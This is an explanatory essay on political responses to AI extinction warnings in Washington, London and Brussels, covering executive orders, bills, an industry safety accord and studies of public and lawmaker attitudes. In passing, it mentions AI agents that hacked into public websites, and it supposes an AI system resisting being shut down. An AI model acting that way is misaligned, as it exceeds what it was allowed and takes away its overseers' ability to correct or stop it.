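Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He also said that when a big company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, made the same accusation against Anthropic that October, after the company's Jack Clark published his essay comparing AI to a pile of clothes that starts to move. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups. Anthropic had supported SB 53, but the strictest duties in that law apply only to developers with more than $500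 million in yearly revenue, so it at least does little harm to startups.

In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), the order affected California most because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

The order seems to reflect the administration's opposition to state AI rules in general rather than contempt for "doomers." That summer, months before Sacks's attack on Anthropic, Republicans had already tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The order's example of a bad law was a Colorado act against algorithmic discrimination, which has nothing to do with extinction. Sacks's account of Anthropic's motives gave the administration one more argument against state rules.

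By the following June, the administration had moved somewhat in the other direction. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release.

### Washington in the autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed it led reporters to ask Trump on September 10 whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered, and said that his concern was failing to "win AI" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He said the United States was about a year ahead of China.

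Four days later, he went further in a series of posts, calling the warnings a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy", and grouping them with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that he also phoned in to a technology conference in Los Angeles to assure the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Sacks had already been blaming the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He now suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

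Sacks's and Trump's theories don't fit together well. Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking rules because they would help it against smaller rivals, while Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would call for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule can hardly do both, but a listener who already distrusts the companies may accept either theory.

In Congress, the warnings revived several bills that members of both parties had written together.

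| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover "catastrophic risk", and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Set up an Energy Department program to test advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control |
| Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |

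Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to pass. Speaker Mike Johnson called the talk of AI wiping out humanity overstated. He said that companies could choose to slow down on their own, but that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Johnson signaled the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections. Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) judged on September 16 that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone.

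Republicans who believed AI was dangerous disagreed about how to regulate it. Senator Thom Tillis rejected Trump's word "hoax", but he wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, with Congress perhaps writing some of them into law afterwards. Hawley went much further at a hearing on September 30, where he called for new regulations and promised a bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party.

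The White House also took up the issue. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) relayed a report that officials were quietly split over whether to rein in AI. The account is second-hand but consistent with what followed. On September 29, the administration issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them. On December 3, officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's central goals. They gave the companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

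Agreeing to outside auditors seems inconsistent with calling AI risk a hoax. Perhaps Trump's posts were mainly for his supporters while his staff took the problem more seriously, or perhaps the accord was an easy way to avoid a law. In either case, his dismissal of AI risk didn't prevent every safety measure. It may have kept the measures voluntary, but his administration had preferred voluntary measures well before September.

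### London and Brussels

British legislators have been more receptive than American ones to campaigners who talk openly about extinction. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, asked members of both houses of Parliament to support binding regulation of the most powerful AI, and more than 100 had done so by December 2025 (Hersey, 2025). Members from several parties, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, have backed its *Campaign Statement*, which cites warnings about extinction from Nobel laureates and company heads. Fortune (2026) reported in July that politicians in London had formally recognized AI as a national and global security threat.

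Those 100 are only about 7% of the roughly 1,450 members of the two houses, and many of them sit in the House of Lords, whose members are unelected. They also haven't secured a law. The Labour Party promised binding regulation of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, and the signatories were still asking for it at the end of 2025. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, has since introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that bills from individual members very rarely become law. ControlAI also advised on a 2026 amendment that would let the government shut down data centers in an AI emergency, but just over ten members supported it.

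The British government never called the danger from AI a hoax, and it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yet it has gone years without passing a law on the most powerful models, so dismissive attitudes can't be the only obstacle to such a law.

The European Union already had the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Constantin reports that the European Commission called for global rules in the week of Coxon's resignation. Commission officials may find the warnings more convincing than Trump does, but the EU also has fewer leading AI companies to lose through regulation.

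### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of the advocates accept that AI needs rules but think talk of extinction gets in the way of the right ones. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's warnings by urging people to recognize "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and turn to today's problems. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists complain that technology leaders are monopolizing the discussion.

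*Nature* warned in a 2023 editorial that if governments picture AI as an all-powerful machine, they could race one another to get it. Such a race would bring in investment and weaken the case for regulating AI companies.

A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although it didn't rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes the committee's view and also objects, on behalf of poorer countries, that wealthy people who worry about future suffering can remain ignorant of suffering that is happening now.

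Advocates have two main replies. *Big bang, low bar* answers *Nature* that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. The first reply is about whether AI risk deserves attention, so someone could accept it and still think present harms are getting too little.

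Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants. The participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. Some groups read five headlines about extinction, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

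The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how much those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First study (3,000 people) | Second study (3,000) | Third study (4,800) |
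|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the seven changes is negative. The researchers tested 69 hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. After the correction, only the +0.18 was clearly significant, and it suggests that reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about present harms. The −0.42 just missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it.

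This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a participant can care about both kinds of risk at once, while a congressional committee has limited time for hearings and can't use the same hour for both superintelligence and deepfakes. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes's careful conclusion that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

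Warnings about extinction don't seem to have distracted lawmakers from AI's present harms. In 2023, the year of the two open letters, American states considered 191 AI bills, more than five times as many as the year before, and enacted 14. According to Hatz and colleagues, these laws dealt with issues including police use of AI, privacy and fake videos in political advertising. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that in late September 2026, when extinction was prominent in the news, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was about AI's effect on electricity bills. Lawmakers might have passed even more such laws if nobody had mentioned extinction, but they have clearly kept working on present harms.

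*Nature*'s concern about a race between nations is harder to dismiss, because governments are racing. But they can do so without believing that AI could cause extinction. Trump and Johnson both stress the race with China while rejecting the warnings.

### What policymakers know

Many of the people who would write rules for AI don't feel that they understand it. Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials in American counties, cities and townships, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Across the two surveys, 52% said they wouldn't feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they would.

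Despite their lack of confidence, officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% in that year. It grew from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may have done more to change their minds than any argument.

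The survey is now dated, and it covered local officials rather than members of Congress. It focused on effects such as surveillance, misinformation and job losses, so an official could support regulation without having thought about extinction. Officials also rated their own knowledge instead of taking a test.

A 2023 YouGov survey of British members of Parliament found a similar pattern. Only 23% felt that they understood what AI meant for citizens and society, while 44% were optimistic about it, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Many of the optimists must therefore not have felt that they understood it. By September 2026, American lawmakers were expressing a broader willingness to regulate, according to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), but this doesn't show that they knew the arguments.

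### How an attitude can become policy

Public attitudes have probably affected policy mainly through the low priority voters give to AI risk. A politician gains little by acting on a danger that voters believe in but rank below the cost of living. Large majorities favor safety standards for AI companies, but hardly anyone will vote against a senator for failing to pass them. On September 15, a week after Coxon's post, Republican senators met for their regular policy lunch. Several of them told Roll Call that they hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth.

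Events can change this faster than arguments can. Solender notes that the parties now cooperate mostly in crises, citing the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have drawn the same lesson, since their letter asking for a vote cited recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked into public websites. Engagious likewise had more success in its focus groups when it cited a real break-in than when it cited the opinions of company heads.

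Labels let politicians avoid an argument. A member of Congress who says that AI is safe may have to explain why, but one who calls the risk a "hoax" or the person warning about it a "doomer" can talk instead about who is behind the warning. Once Trump had added AI takeover to his list of hoaxes, a Republican who took it seriously was also contradicting the president. Tillis did so, but he was retiring. Hatz and colleagues point to research suggesting that on polarized issues people tend to follow their party's leaders and rely less on the substance. That would give a leader's label more influence than a columnist's, and it could help explain why concern has stayed flat among conservatives. But no one has measured whether the labels changed any votes in Congress.

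People who dismiss the warnings can still support some of the same rules for other reasons. In July 2025, for example, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote came after Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, turned against a compromise because she thought it left children and musicians unprotected. People worried about extinction also wanted to protect state laws, and they got this result without having to persuade the Senate that extinction was likely.

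Campaigners have noticed these attitudes. In September 2026, Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both spoke at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington, where Trahan promoted her bill. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, because warnings of extinction haven't led to lasting public action. Engagious suggests starting with jobs, data centers and harm to children, and raising catastrophe only later. It found that conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but were more open to specific measures.

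Such alliances have a drawback for anyone concerned mainly with AI risk. A law that protects children from chatbots, or households from high electricity bills, may do nothing about a system that resists being shut down.

### China, money and the calendar

Competition with China explains much of the opposition to AI rules, independently of the advocates' reputation. A person can think AI might escape human control and still believe that slowing down alone would hand the technology to a rival. Officials who dislike the rules can also use this argument as a respectable reason to oppose them, so we can't assume it is always their real motive.

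Economic interest is an equally plausible explanation. Trump said that AI and data centers would be the greatest engine of economic development in history. Basu lists a booming stock market and the construction of data centers and power plants among the reasons AI appeals to Trump, along with "an elite 'expert' class telling him no". In Basu's account, dislike of the people warning about AI is only one of several reasons, and it came late, since Trump had favored rapid AI development from the start.

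The industry also spends money on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, backs candidates who favor light regulation. Its funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in 2026. A candidate may oppose strict rules because they dislike doomers, want the money or fear attack advertisements, but would probably give voters the same reasons in each case.

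Ordinary legislative obstacles matter too. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican there, cited the tight timetable and other priorities as reasons he didn't expect a vote on AI. Some resistance came from people who want stronger rules. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would override state laws for three years, which made it unpopular with some AI safety advocates and some Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak.

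Tillis's position and Britain's long delay both suggest that winning over the skeptics would not be enough to get a law passed, so dismissal is probably not the main obstacle. In the Engagious focus groups, some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China to do the same. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so their objection was to acting alone.
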